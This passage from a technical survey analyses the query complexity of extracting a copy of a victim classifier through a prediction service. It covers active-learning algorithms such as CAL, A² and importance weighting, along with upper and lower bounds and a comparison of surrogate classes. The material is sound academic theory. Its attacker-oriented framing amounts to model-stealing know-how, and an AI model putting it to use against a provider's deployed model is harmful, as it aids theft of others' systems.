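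The main difficulty in the proof is that the attacker also learns something from unflagged inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues deal with this by counting. Any $k$ inputs in the pool are close to perpendicular if $k$ is at most about $d/\log m$, and a randomly oriented victim then flags all $k$ of them with probability at most about $(p \log(1/p))^k$. An attacker who makes $r$ queries can find $k$ flagged inputs in at most $(er/k)^k$ different ways, one for each choice of the queries that succeed. Its overall chance is therefore at most about

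$$\left(\frac{er}{k} \cdot p \log\frac{1}{p}\right)^k,$$

which is small unless $r$ is at least of order $k/p$, up to logarithmic factors. A good surrogate would itself lead the attacker to $d$ flagged inputs with only about $d$ more queries, so getting a good surrogate must be just as expensive.

Sharma's bound for Gaussian inputs looks incompatible with this, since it promises about $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels for every linear victim. The two agree because Sharma sets no limit on $m$. To get by with $d\log_2(1/p)$ labels, the lower bound requires

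$$\log m \gtrsim \frac{1}{p \log_2(1/p)}.$$

With constants and hidden factors set to one, this is about 3.5 million inputs for $p = 0.01$ and about $10^{327}$ for $p = 0.0001$. A pool that large would include inputs extremely far from the origin, which serve the same purpose as the constructed inputs $1000u$ and $-1000u$. The hidden factors would make the required pool smaller, but its size still grows almost exponentially in $1/p$.

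An attacker who can construct inputs has to search for flagged inputs only once. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that first estimates $p$ with about $\min(1/p, 1/\varepsilon)$ random queries. It then finds a rough direction for $w^*$ and improves it in rounds, each using about $d$ constructed queries near the estimated boundary. The total is of order $1/p + d \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with nearly $d/p$ for a pool of realistic size. The algorithm doesn't rely on far-away inputs, and it still works if the victim is only approximately linear. If the attacker starts with a few randomly drawn flagged inputs, the $1/p$ term disappears.

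### Trading labels for natural inputs

The table summarizes the trade-off for linear victim classifiers. It omits constants and factors logarithmic in $d$. It also omits factors logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ where the entry already contains a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

| Attacker may send | Natural inputs follow | Labels | Natural inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any input | any distribution | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
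| Pool inputs | uniform on the sphere, boundary through the centre | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| Pool inputs | Sharma's two conditions | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | finite, but with no common bound |
| $m$ pool inputs | Gaussian, victim flags a share of about $\varepsilon$ | at least $d/(\varepsilon \log m)$ | $m$ |
| Any input | unknown, no samples | no guarantee | none |

An attacker with many natural inputs may not need to construct any. If the inputs are well spread and the victim flags about half of them, querying from this pool works nearly as well as constructing inputs, and the queries look like ordinary traffic. But if the victim detects rare events, even a pool of $m = 10^9$ inputs hardly reduces the number of labels, because $\log m$ is only about 21.

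Prior knowledge of the victim can also make up for a limited pool. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) considers linear classifiers whose direction comes from a known list of $K$ possibilities. An attacker can then label $N$ given points by querying on the order of $K + \log N$ of them, while without such a list it can take on the order of $N$ queries. For example, if the victim compares a single unknown feature with a threshold, $K$ is the number of features. With 64 features and 10,000 inputs, $K + \log_2 N$ is about 77.

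An attacker who has few natural inputs but can construct queries should probably use the natural inputs to check when to stop. Suppose it has 3,000 natural inputs with 64 features. Using them as a sample for point location guarantees only that the disagreement rate is at most about $d/N$, or 2%. The attacker could instead narrow down the candidates for the victim with constructed queries, chosen without looking at the natural inputs, and stop when all remaining candidates agree on all 3,000. As in CAL's stopping check, it can then be 95% confident that the candidates agree on at least 99.9% of natural inputs. This check needs about $3/\varepsilon$ inputs regardless of the number of features. However, the number of queries then depends on how close natural inputs lie to the boundary. Sharma analyses a similar search and gives a mixture of three Gaussians for which the search needs arbitrarily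 many labels at a fixed $\varepsilon$.

An attacker with no natural inputs and no knowledge of their distribution has no guarantee of fidelity because, as Wang and Dughmi point out, all the probability could lie on inputs it never queried. If the victim is linear, the attacker can still try to make the remaining uncertainty negligible. For a victim with 64 parameters of 24 bits each, roughly 1,500 well-chosen labels would determine the parameters about as precisely as the victim stores them, and the surrogate would then differ from the victim only on inputs almost exactly on the boundary. This doesn't work if the victim is an interval, because there is always a gap between the queried points, and the attacker needs natural inputs to tell whether customers' inputs fall in it.

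## Upper bounds when the attacker's class does not contain the victim

CAL is unsafe when the attacker's class $H$ does not contain the victim, because it permanently discards any classifier that disagrees with one of the victim's answers. Every member of $H$ then disagrees with the victim somewhere, so a single answer can eliminate the best surrogate, the classifier the attacker is looking for, whose disagreement rate is the minimum $\nu$.

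### How a misspecified attacker goes wrong

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the attacker's class consists of thresholds. The victim gives label 1 to inputs from 0.6 onward and to inputs between 0.49 and 0.51. The best surrogate is the threshold at 0.6, which disagrees with the victim only between 0.49 and 0.51, so $\nu = 0.02$.

If the attacker runs CAL, the result depends on the first input that falls between 0.49 and 0.6. If this input lies above 0.51, the victim answers 0, which rules out all lower thresholds. The attacker then never queries the extra region and finds the best surrogate. If the input lies in the extra region, which happens with probability 2/11 (18%), the victim answers 1, which rules out all higher thresholds, including the best surrogate. The attacker then infers label 1 for everything between 0.51 and 0.6 without querying, and ends up with a threshold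 near 0.49, which has 91% fidelity instead of 98%.

More queries do not help, because the attacker never sends another input from the range where the surrogate is wrong. The attacker also gets no warning, since the version space never becomes empty and CAL's stopping check would suggest a nearly perfect copy. Binary search always fails against this victim because its first query is 0.5. A passive attacker needs many more labels but avoids this failure, because among 1,000 random labels the threshold at 0.49 gets about 90 wrong and the one at 0.6 gets about 20 wrong.

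The problem is sampling bias. Of the first 20 queries in the binary search, 15 lie within 0.01 of 0.49, and none lies between 0.51 and 0.6. The threshold at 0.49 fits these labels perfectly, while the best surrogate fits them poorly. An attacker who reuses the labels to train a different kind of model has the same problem. For example, if it chose its queries to locate a linear boundary, the labels give it little information about how well a decision tree does away from that boundary.

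### The A² algorithm

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published the first general remedy in 2006, an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active"). It keeps CAL's idea of querying only where the remaining classifiers disagree, but requires much stronger evidence before discarding one. Starting with $V = H$, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Draw inputs from $D$ and query the victim on those that fall in the region of disagreement of $V$.
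2. For every classifier in $V$, use the answers to compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on its disagreement rate with the victim inside this region.
3. Discard each classifier whose lower bound is higher than the smallest upper bound of any classifier in $V$.
4. Work out the new, smaller region of disagreement and go back to step 1 with fresh inputs.

The attacker stops once the confidence bounds show that no remaining classifier is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one.

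As long as all the confidence bounds are correct, step 3 never eliminates the best surrogate. Its lower bound is at most its true disagreement rate, which is at most that of any other classifier, which is at most that classifier's upper bound. Even a hundred wrong answers raise its estimated disagreement rate only slightly.

The attacker can safely ignore the inputs outside the region. All classifiers in $V$ agree there, so although they may be wrong about the victim, their shared mistakes raise each classifier's disagreement rate with the victim by the same amount and don't affect which classifier is best. In A², agreement within $V$ reveals only the best surrogate's label, rather than the victim's label as in CAL, but the best surrogate's label is all the attacker needs.

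In the threshold example, the attacker has to discard the threshold at 0.49, whose disagreement rate is seven percentage points above the minimum. If both estimates are about right, confidence intervals of ±3.5 points are narrow enough to separate the two. At 95% confidence, intervals this narrow take about 1,500 random labels. Now suppose the region of disagreement has already shrunk to the inputs between 0.4 and 0.7. The same seven points make up 23% of this region, so intervals of ±11.7 points are enough, and these take only about 136 labels. (The bounds have to hold for all thresholds at once, which takes more labels in both cases.)

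According to Hanneke's 2011 paper on rates of convergence, A² provably never does significantly worse than a passive learner who picks the classifier with the fewest errors. This guarantee matters to an attacker because methods for the realizable case can do far worse. A²'s advantage over the passive learner depends on how far the region of disagreement shrinks.

### Importance weighting

A² avoids bias by sampling at random within the region of disagreement. An attacker can instead sample unevenly and correct for the bias afterwards, as importance weighted active learning (IWAL, 2009) does.

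For each input $x_i$ drawn from $D$, the attacker picks a probability $p_i > 0$, which may depend on all earlier answers, and queries the victim with that probability. An answer obtained this way counts $1/p_i$ times. If $Q_i$ is 1 when the attacker queries $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated disagreement rate of a classifier $h$ after $n$ inputs is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i}{p_i}\,\mathbb{1}\big[h(x_i) \neq f^*(x_i)\big].$$

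Since $Q_i/p_i$ equals 1 on average, the estimate is unbiased, however unevenly the attacker spreads its queries.

Suppose the attacker's current surrogate in the threshold example has its threshold at 0.49, and the attacker queries inputs between 0.51 and 0.6 with probability 0.05. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 90 fall in this range, and the attacker queries four or five of them. Each answer differs from the surrogate's prediction and has a weight of 20, so the estimated disagreement rate is about 9%, which is correct. CAL sets the query probability in this range to zero, so weighting cannot correct for the missing answers.

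A small $p_i$ makes the estimate noisy. With these numbers, the standard deviation is about four percentage points, so the attacker would need a few thousand inputs to be confident that the best surrogate is better. The probabilities should therefore be high for inputs whose answers could change the choice of surrogate and low for the others.

The original IWAL sets the probability of querying $x$ according to how much the losses of the remaining classifiers on $x$ could differ, and it still discards classifiers along the way. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) uses no version space, so the attacker never discards a classifier and later answers can undo an early mistake. For each new input $x$, the attacker finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error so far and the best one that gives $x$ the other label. Let $G$ be the difference between their errors. If $G$ is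 small, the label of $x$ is in serious doubt and the attacker queries it. If $G$ is large, the query probability after $k$ inputs is of order $\log(k)/(kG^2)$. For $k = 10{,}000$ and $G = 0.1$, with constants set to one, this is about 9%.

The weighted labels also give unbiased estimates for classifiers outside $H$. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the provider runs can therefore choose queries with a linear class and later train a tree on the weighted answers. However, the guarantee of few queries holds only for the class used to choose the queries, and the estimates for other models may be too noisy to be of much use.

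*Active Learning with Disagreement Graphs* (Cortes, De Salvo and colleagues) presents two improvements to IWAL. IWAL-D uses the disagreements between pairs of classifiers to discard bad ones sooner, and provably needs fewer labels than IWAL. IZOOM also zooms in on the current version space as it shrinks, which lowers the best-in-class error $\nu$ itself. This especially matters to an attacker whose class does not contain the victim, because otherwise $\nu$ limits fidelity whatever queries the attacker chooses.

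### The classical bound and its two regimes

To reach excess disagreement $\varepsilon$, a passive attacker needs about $d(\nu+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ random labels. An attacker who uses A² processes about as many inputs but queries only those in the region of disagreement. The number of queries is therefore roughly the passive attacker's label count multiplied by the probability of that region.

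Consider a classifier whose excess disagreement is at most $\varepsilon$. It disagrees with the victim on at most a share $\nu + \varepsilon$ of inputs, and the best surrogate disagrees with the victim on a share $\nu$. So the two classifiers disagree with each other on at most $2\nu + \varepsilon$. If $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient, now measured around the best surrogate instead of the victim, the region of disagreement of all such classifiers has a probability of at most $\theta(2\nu+\varepsilon)$. Multiplying by the passive number gives, up to constants,

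$$\theta(\nu+\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{d(\nu+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2} \;\approx\; \theta\, d\left(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\right).$$

This is the cost of the last round, in which the excess falls from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Earlier rounds have larger targets. Adding them up changes the $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ term by only a constant factor, since each round's share is four times that of the round before, but the 1 recurs in every round. The total is of order

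$$\theta\, d\left(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{d(\nu+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for passive learning, leaving out the terms in $\delta$ and some logarithmic factors. (To reach the single factor of $\theta$, the attacker has to compare classifiers in pairs, on the inputs where they differ, instead of bounding each one's disagreement rate separately as in the basic form of A².)

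As long as $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $\nu$, the logarithmic term dominates and the attack proceeds almost as in the realizable case, with each halving of $\varepsilon$ taking about $\theta d$ more queries. Once $\varepsilon$ is well below $\nu$, each halving quadruples the number of queries. If the best linear surrogate disagrees with the victim on 5% of inputs, the attacker can reach about 90% fidelity while the logarithmic term still dominates. Most of the queries are then spent raising fidelity from 90% towards the ceiling of 95%. In general, no algorithm avoids the quadratic term unless the surrogate may abstain on some inputs, as in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention* (2021).

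This reverses a conclusion from the realizable case, where choosing queries pays off more and more as the attacker demands higher fidelity. For a misspecified attacker the advantage levels off. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the passive number divided by the active one tends to

$$\frac{d\nu/\varepsilon^2}{\theta\, d\,\nu^2/\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{\theta\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$ and $\theta = 2$, the value for thresholds, the saving is at most a factor of ten. With $\theta = 20$, the classical bound guarantees no saving. A² illustrates why. If classifiers about as good as the best surrogate disagree on the label of almost every input, the region of disagreement never shrinks and the attacker queries nearly every input.

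### Removing θ from the leading term

For almost twenty years, every general analysis had a factor like $\theta$ in front of the $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ term. Whether active learning helps a misspecified learner therefore seemed to depend on the class and the distribution. Hanneke's *Activized Learning*, for example, describes the known agnostic bounds as improvements over passive learning "in many cases". *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) still lists disagreement-based methods among the most popular approaches, although its own algorithm did better on image classification datasets.

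In 2025 Hanneke proved that the factor is unnecessary. For every class of finite VC dimension, the leading term in the optimal number of queries is of order

$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

again leaving out the term in $\delta$. This is the passive leading term $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ multiplied by $\nu$. So if the best surrogate disagrees with the victim on 5% of inputs, the leading term is smaller than the passive one by a factor of about 20, and if it disagrees on 1%, by a factor of about 100. Texts from before 2025 that make the gain conditional on a small disagreement coefficient are out of date on this point. The title of the paper, *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, is accurate for the leading term.

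In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) describe the strategy behind the result as adaptively isolating the regions of high variance while gradually pruning the class. They use a similar strategy to close a twenty-year-old logarithmic gap in passive learning from noisy labels. Their method looks for two classifiers that both seem nearly optimal but disagree on many inputs. It then sets those inputs aside, treats them separately, and repeats the search on the rest.

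For extraction, the size of the set-aside region $W$ matters most, and it never grows much beyond a probability of $2\nu$. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ are both nearly optimal outside $W$ but disagree with each other there on a share $s$ of all inputs. With two classes, exactly one of them is right wherever they disagree, so one of them, say $f$, is wrong on at least $s/2$. Moving the inputs where they disagree into $W$ therefore removes at least $s/2$ from the disagreement between $f$ and the victim outside $W$. Since $f$ was already nearly optimal there, the lowest disagreement with the victim that any classifier achieves outside $W$ also falls by nearly $s/2$. This minimum starts at $\nu$ and cannot go below zero, so the shares moved into $W$ add up to not much more than $2\nu$.

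The region of disagreement could have a probability of $\theta \nu$ because it contains every input on which even one unusual classifier differs from the others. The inputs in $W$ come only from pairs that differ substantially. Processing the usual $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ inputs and querying those in $W$ takes about

$$2\nu \cdot \frac{d\nu}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{2d\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels, which has the right order without any factor of $\theta$. Outside $W$, all nearly optimal classifiers are close to each other. Comparing them is then much like realizable learning, because few answers favour one over another unless it really is better. If they differ on a share of about $\varepsilon$, roughly $d/\varepsilon$ random labels are enough. (This calculation explains the orders of magnitude but isn't a proof. A proof has to establish that the attacker can find suitable pairs from a limited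 number of labels.)

Hanneke and colleagues explain why, in their setting, the learner cannot save effort by comparing each classifier with the best one found so far instead of searching through all pairs. The classifier that looks best on a finite sample may be far from the true best, so distances measured from it can be misleading. They also show that the learner can end up with a single member of the class by treating the regions separately and then outputting any classifier in the class that meets an error limit in each region.

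The complete bound includes a lower-order term, which grows more slowly than $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This term has to be large for some classes because the guarantee covers every victim, including those inside the class. For those victims $\nu = 0$ and the leading term vanishes, so the lower-order term must account for all of the queries. Stealing a linear classifier can then take about $d/\varepsilon$ pool queries if the distribution is unfavourable. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier lower bounds, and an attack that is "always better than passive" can still need many queries.

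Ben-David and colleagues say it is an open question how much a victim's consistent answers help an active attacker. In one simple case they point out, $H$ contains only two classifiers, which differ on $K$ inputs. The attacker can learn the victim's label on each of these inputs by querying all $K$, so $K$ queries are enough however small $\varepsilon$ is. A passive attacker needs on the order of $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ queries. For $K = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, with constants set to one, the active attacker uses 1,000 queries and the passive attacker needs 10,000. This shortcut isn't available for linear classifiers on real-valued features, where $K$ is infinite.

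### Imitating a victim that is 95% linear

Consider an attacker who uses halfspaces in 64 dimensions to copy a victim that no halfspace matches on more than 95% of inputs. So $d = 64$ and $\nu = 0.05$, and let the target be $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With all constants set to one, a passive attacker needs

$$\frac{64 \times 0.06}{0.01^2} = 38{,}400$$

labels. The classical leading term with $\theta = 8$ is $8 \times 64 \times 25 = 12{,}800$, and the new leading term is $64 \times 25 = 1{,}600$. In each case the attacker gets a surrogate with 94% fidelity, one point below the best that any halfspace can do.

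The lower-order terms narrow the gap considerably. The classical bound has an additional term of $\theta d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 3,400 labels. The table adds $d/\varepsilon$ to the new bound. Any guarantee for linear classifiers that holds under every distribution must include a term at least this large, up to logarithmic factors.

| Excess $\varepsilon$ | Fidelity | Passive | Classical bound, $\theta = 8$ | New leading term plus $d/\varepsilon$ |
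|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 2,560 | about 2,700 | about 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 38,400 | about 16,200 | 8,000 |
| 0.001 | 94.9% | 3,264,000 | about 1,285,000 | 224,000 |

At 94% fidelity, the lower-order term accounts for 6,400 of the 8,000 queries. The leading term exceeds it only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\nu^2 = 0.0025$, where the attacker is within a quarter of a percentage point of the fidelity ceiling. The number of queries falls by the full factor of 20 only in the limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$; at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it falls by a factor of about 15. On a favourable distribution, such as uniform inputs on the sphere, the lower-order term may well be smaller than $d/\varepsilon$.

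The classical column probably understates the number of queries A² needs. In this example, classifiers with an excess of at most 0.01 can differ from the best halfspace on up to $2\nu + \varepsilon = 11\%$ of inputs. If the inputs are uniform on the 64-dimensional sphere, then for about 99% of them, some halfspace within that distance of the best one disagrees with it. The analysis then guarantees an A² attacker almost no reduction in queries, although the version space may be smaller in practice.

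Choosing a victim that the attacker's class cannot imitate well mainly makes the last few points of fidelity harder to reach. An attacker needs at most a few thousand queries to get to 90%, and random queries do nearly as well as chosen ones. Going from 94% to 94.9% multiplies the number of queries by 28, even under the new bound. An attacker who can make that many queries would probably do better with a richer class that has a smaller $\nu$.

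### The cost of computing the queries

All of these bounds count queries but not the attacker's computing time, which is a more serious obstacle here than in the realizable case. For linear classifiers in the realizable case, some halfspace fits all the labels, so CAL needs only linear programs. A misspecified attacker has to find the halfspace that contradicts the fewest labels. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Trying every possible labeling is impractical, since the standard upper bound on the number of ways halfspaces can label 1,000 inputs in 64 dimensions is about $10^{104}$.

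A² is especially demanding in its basic form because it needs confidence bounds for every classifier in the version space. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni found a simpler method in 2007. For each new input, the attacker finds the classifier with the fewest errors among those that label it 1, and does the same for those that label it 0. If one of the two has clearly fewer errors, the attacker records that classifier's label without querying. Otherwise it queries the victim. Later classifiers must fit all the labels recorded this way but may contradict the victim's answers. The attacker doesn't need to store a version space, but it must still run two searches for each input.

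In practice an attacker would replace these searches with an easier method such as logistic regression, which minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. The guarantees then no longer apply, because the classifier with the lowest loss may disagree with the victim on far more than a share $\nu$ of inputs, though it may still be a good surrogate. NP-hardness is a worst-case result and is weak evidence of how hard a particular victim is to copy, so a provider should not rely on it for protection.

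An attacker can also reduce computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. For Gaussian inputs and synthesized queries, the efficient algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues reaches a disagreement rate of at most $C\nu + \varepsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. If $C$ were 3, an attacker with $\nu = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would be guaranteed only 84% fidelity. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the victim is almost exactly linear.

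When the victim is exactly linear, an attacker can query far-away inputs instead of searching for rare ones. These queries no longer help when the attacker's class does not contain the victim, because the victim could behave arbitrarily that far out without noticeably raising $\nu$. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that a misspecified attacker cannot avoid the search. This matters for neural networks, whose behaviour far from their training data can be erratic even if the provider takes no precautions.

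As with logistic regression, there is an algorithm for finite classes that uses close to the fewest possible queries on each individual problem. If any method, however slow, can reach a disagreement rate of order $\nu$ with $m^*$ queries for a given class $H$ and input distribution, this algorithm reaches a rate of the same order with about $m^* \log |H|$ queries. The guarantee covers only a constant multiple of $\nu$, so it does not help an attacker who wants at most 6% disagreement when the minimum is 5%.

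Improving on the factor of $\log |H|$ is NP-hard in general, so even if a much shorter sequence of queries exists, no efficient algorithm can find it for every class unless P = NP. The factor grows with the size of the class, from about 10 for 1,000 candidate classifiers (using base-2 logarithms) to 1,536 for all linear classifiers with 64 parameters of 24 bits each. An algorithm that has to keep a weight for each of those $2^{1536}$ linear classifiers could not run.

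## Lower bounds for a misspecified attacker and ways around them

With the best known methods, a misspecified attacker's query count still includes a term of order $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$. *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) showed that an active attacker cannot, in general, use the victim's consistent answers to remove this term. According to Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's summary of the result in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention*, misspecification alone can force a learner to request on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, even if no label is random and the class contains only two classifiers.

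### A victim made of coin tosses

Suppose the attacker's class contains only $h_0$, which labels every input 0, and $h_1$, which labels every input 1. There are a billion possible inputs, all equally likely. We build the victim by tossing a slightly biased coin once for each input and making the result that input's permanent label. The coin lands on 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ or $1/2-\varepsilon$, and the attacker does not know which.

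With so many tosses, the share of inputs with label 1 very nearly equals the coin's probability. One surrogate therefore disagrees with the victim on a share $1/2-\varepsilon$ of inputs and the other on $1/2+\varepsilon$. The wrong surrogate has an excess disagreement of $2\varepsilon$, so the attacker must find out which way the coin is biased.

The victim's consistency does not help the attacker, because repeating an input returns the same label and the label of a new input is an independent coin toss. After $n$ queries the expected number of 1s is $n/2 + \varepsilon n$ or $n/2 - \varepsilon n$, while chance moves the count by about $\sqrt{n}/2$. The bias becomes visible only once $\varepsilon n$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}/2$, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

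For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 100 queries produce 51 or 49 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the attacker is still close to guessing. It needs about 6,800 queries to choose correctly 95% of the time, or about 27,000 if $\varepsilon = 0.005$.

This calculation averages over all the victims that the coin could produce. But an attacker who fails too often on average must fail too often against at least one of them, and that victim is an ordinary function with fixed labels. (A surrogate from outside the class could label half of the inputs 1 and the rest 0, which gives an excess of exactly $\varepsilon$ without any queries. To rule this out, the coin needs a slightly larger bias, which changes only the constant.)

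### From $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$

Both surrogates in this example are nearly worthless, since $\nu$ is almost 1/2. For a smaller $\nu$, let the two surrogates differ only on a region of probability $w$, and let them agree with each other and with the victim everywhere else. Inside the region, the victim's labels again come from coin tosses, now with probability $1/2 \pm \gamma$ of a 1. The better surrogate disagrees with the victim on

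$$w\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma\right) = \nu,$$

and the worse one on $2w\gamma$ more than that. Setting $w\gamma = \varepsilon$ makes this difference $2\varepsilon$, as before, and gives $w = 2(\nu + \varepsilon)$. The attacker now has to detect a bias of

$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{2(\nu+\varepsilon)},$$

which takes on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ queries, or $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is at most $\nu$.

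With $\nu = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the disputed region contains 12% of the inputs, and the better surrogate is right on about 58% of them. An attacker who sends only disputed inputs needs about 100 queries to identify the better surrogate with 95% confidence. A passive attacker needs about 800, because only 12% of random inputs fall in the region. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they need about 7,000 and 69,000 queries, respectively. Choosing queries reduces the number needed by a factor of $1/w$, or roughly $1/(2\nu)$, but no more, because every disputed label gives equally little information.

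Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, added the VC dimension to this bound. They take $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way and put most of the probability on one of them, whose label is always the same. The other $d-1$ inputs share a probability of $2(\nu+2\varepsilon)$, and each has its own coin, which may lean either way. A learner must find the direction for at least three quarters of these coins, at a cost of order $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ each. The total is

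$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \qquad\text{for } 2\varepsilon \leq \nu \leq \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

This matches the leading term that Hanneke proved achievable in 2025, so for small $\varepsilon$ only the constants and the lower-order terms remain open.

The labels in this proof are random, so a learner that repeats a query gets a new coin toss. For linear classifiers, a victim that always gives the same answer to the same query can be just as hard to steal. To construct such a victim, we replace each of the $d-1$ inputs with a tight cluster of very many inputs and fix each input's label in advance with a separate toss of its cluster's coin. A linear classifier gains nothing by splitting a cluster, because the labels within it follow no pattern.

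The theorem is evidence about how the number of queries grows, but only weak evidence about how large it is, because the proof uses a constant of 1/125. This matters if a provider wants to quote a minimum number of queries. For $d = 64$, $\nu = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 1,600, but the proof shows only that an attacker needs about 25 queries to succeed half of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the proven minimum is about 1,400.

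### Constructed inputs do not help

For linear victims, constructed inputs can reduce the number of queries from about $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because labels far from the natural inputs still depend on the same boundary. The coin-toss victim's labels on distant inputs have no such connection. An attacker who constructs an input inside the disputed region gets one more toss. On inputs that customers never send, the victim's label can be 0 whichever way the coin leans, since labels on inputs of probability zero do not affect $\nu$.

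More powerful queries would not help much either. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) studies learners who can submit a set of inputs and ask for one that has a given label. With these queries, the worst-case lower bound is still of order $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$. Prediction services also do not offer such queries.

### Which victims are this hard?

The proof requires a victim whose labels in the disputed region have no pattern. A trained model's labels usually do have one, because the model tends to give similar inputs the same label. In the earlier threshold example, all inputs in the extra region between 0.49 and 0.51 have the same label, so an attacker who suspects such a region needs one query inside it and two binary searches to find its ends. The lower bound assumes that the victim could be any function, so it does not apply to this attacker.

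The size of the model also limits how long $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth can last. If the attacker knows the victim's format and the victim fits into $B$ bits, there are at most $2^B$ candidates, and a passive attacker who outputs any candidate that fits all the labels needs about $0.7B/\varepsilon$ labels. For a small network with 1,000 parameters of 24 bits each, that is about 17 million labels for 99.9% fidelity. The number of labels grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, and the surrogate can become arbitrarily faithful, although finding a candidate that fits all the labels may be computationally infeasible. The coin-toss victim is an exception only because a list of a billion tosses takes a billion bits to store.

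As in the upper bounds, the quadratic term matters only as total disagreement falls from about $2\nu$ to $\nu$. At $\varepsilon = \nu$, $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ equals $d$. Before that point, the lower bounds from the realizable case still apply because, as Hanneke and Yang note, realizable problems are a special case of problems with noise.

The expression depends on $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ only through their ratio. Bringing the excess down to a tenth of $\nu$ takes about $100d$ queries whether $\nu$ is 20% or 0.1%. So an attacker who finds a class with a smaller $\nu$ gets a better copy, and bringing the excess down to the same fraction of $\nu$ takes more queries only if the new class has a larger $d$.

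### A larger class

In his work on rates of convergence, Hanneke lists the fixed class of limited expressiveness as one of two main limitations of the early agnostic results. An attacker, however, can choose another class. A richer class usually has a smaller $\nu$ and a larger $d$, so switching to one helps when the benefit of the smaller $\nu$ outweighs the effect of the larger $d$.

Suppose the victim takes 64 features, and the best halfspace disagrees with it on 5% of inputs while the best quadratic classifier disagrees on only 1%. A quadratic classifier also uses the squares and pairwise products of the features, so it has $d = 2{,}145$ terms, including the constant. The table lists $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2 + d/\varepsilon$ for both classes, with all constants set to one and $\varepsilon$ chosen to reach the stated fidelity.

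| Fidelity | Halfspaces ($d = 64$, $\nu = 0.05$) | Quadratic classifiers ($d = 2{,}145$, $\nu = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,300 | 23,900 |
| 94% | 8,000 | 43,000 |
| 94.9% | 224,000 | 52,400 |
| 98% | impossible | 217,000 |

The halfspace is the better choice up to about 94.75%. Beyond that, an attacker who keeps using a halfspace spends queries on tiny improvements within the wrong class. A quadratic surrogate can reach 98% with fewer queries than a halfspace needs to reach 94.9%. The term $d/\varepsilon$ accounts for nearly all of the quadratic attacker's queries, but it covers unfavourable distributions, so the actual number may be much lower.

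The attacker does not know either value of $\nu$ in advance, but it can train a halfspace and compare it with the victim on 1,000 fresh random inputs. This measures a disagreement rate near 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the rate stops falling as the attacker adds training labels, the class of halfspaces is probably too small.

Constructing inputs becomes harder in a larger class. Most combinations of values for a quadratic classifier's 2,145 terms do not correspond to any input, since the square of a feature has to match the feature itself. This is an obstacle to running a method for linear classifiers on these terms, even though the classifier is linear in them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise this problem for kernel machines, which also apply a linear classifier to transformed features.

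A larger class does not contradict Kääriäinen's result. To fit the coin-toss victim, a class must be able to label the disputed inputs in nearly every possible way, so its VC dimension would be about as large as the number of those inputs.

### Abstention

An attacker can also keep its class and let the surrogate abstain from labelling some inputs. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy measure such a surrogate by Chow's (1970) error, which counts a wrong label as 1 and an abstention as $1/2 - p$ for some small $p > 0$. With $p = 0.01$, an abstention counts as 0.49, slightly less than the average of 0.5 for a random guess. The surrogate's error must come within $\varepsilon$ of $\nu$, the error of the best classifier in $H$, which cannot abstain.

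The disputed region with bias $\gamma$ shows why this helps. If $\gamma$ is larger than $p$, the attacker can detect the bias with on the order of $1/p^2$ queries and then use the better label. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $p$, abstaining has a lower expected loss than either label, so the attacker does not need to know which label is more likely. In both cases about $1/p^2$ queries are enough, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

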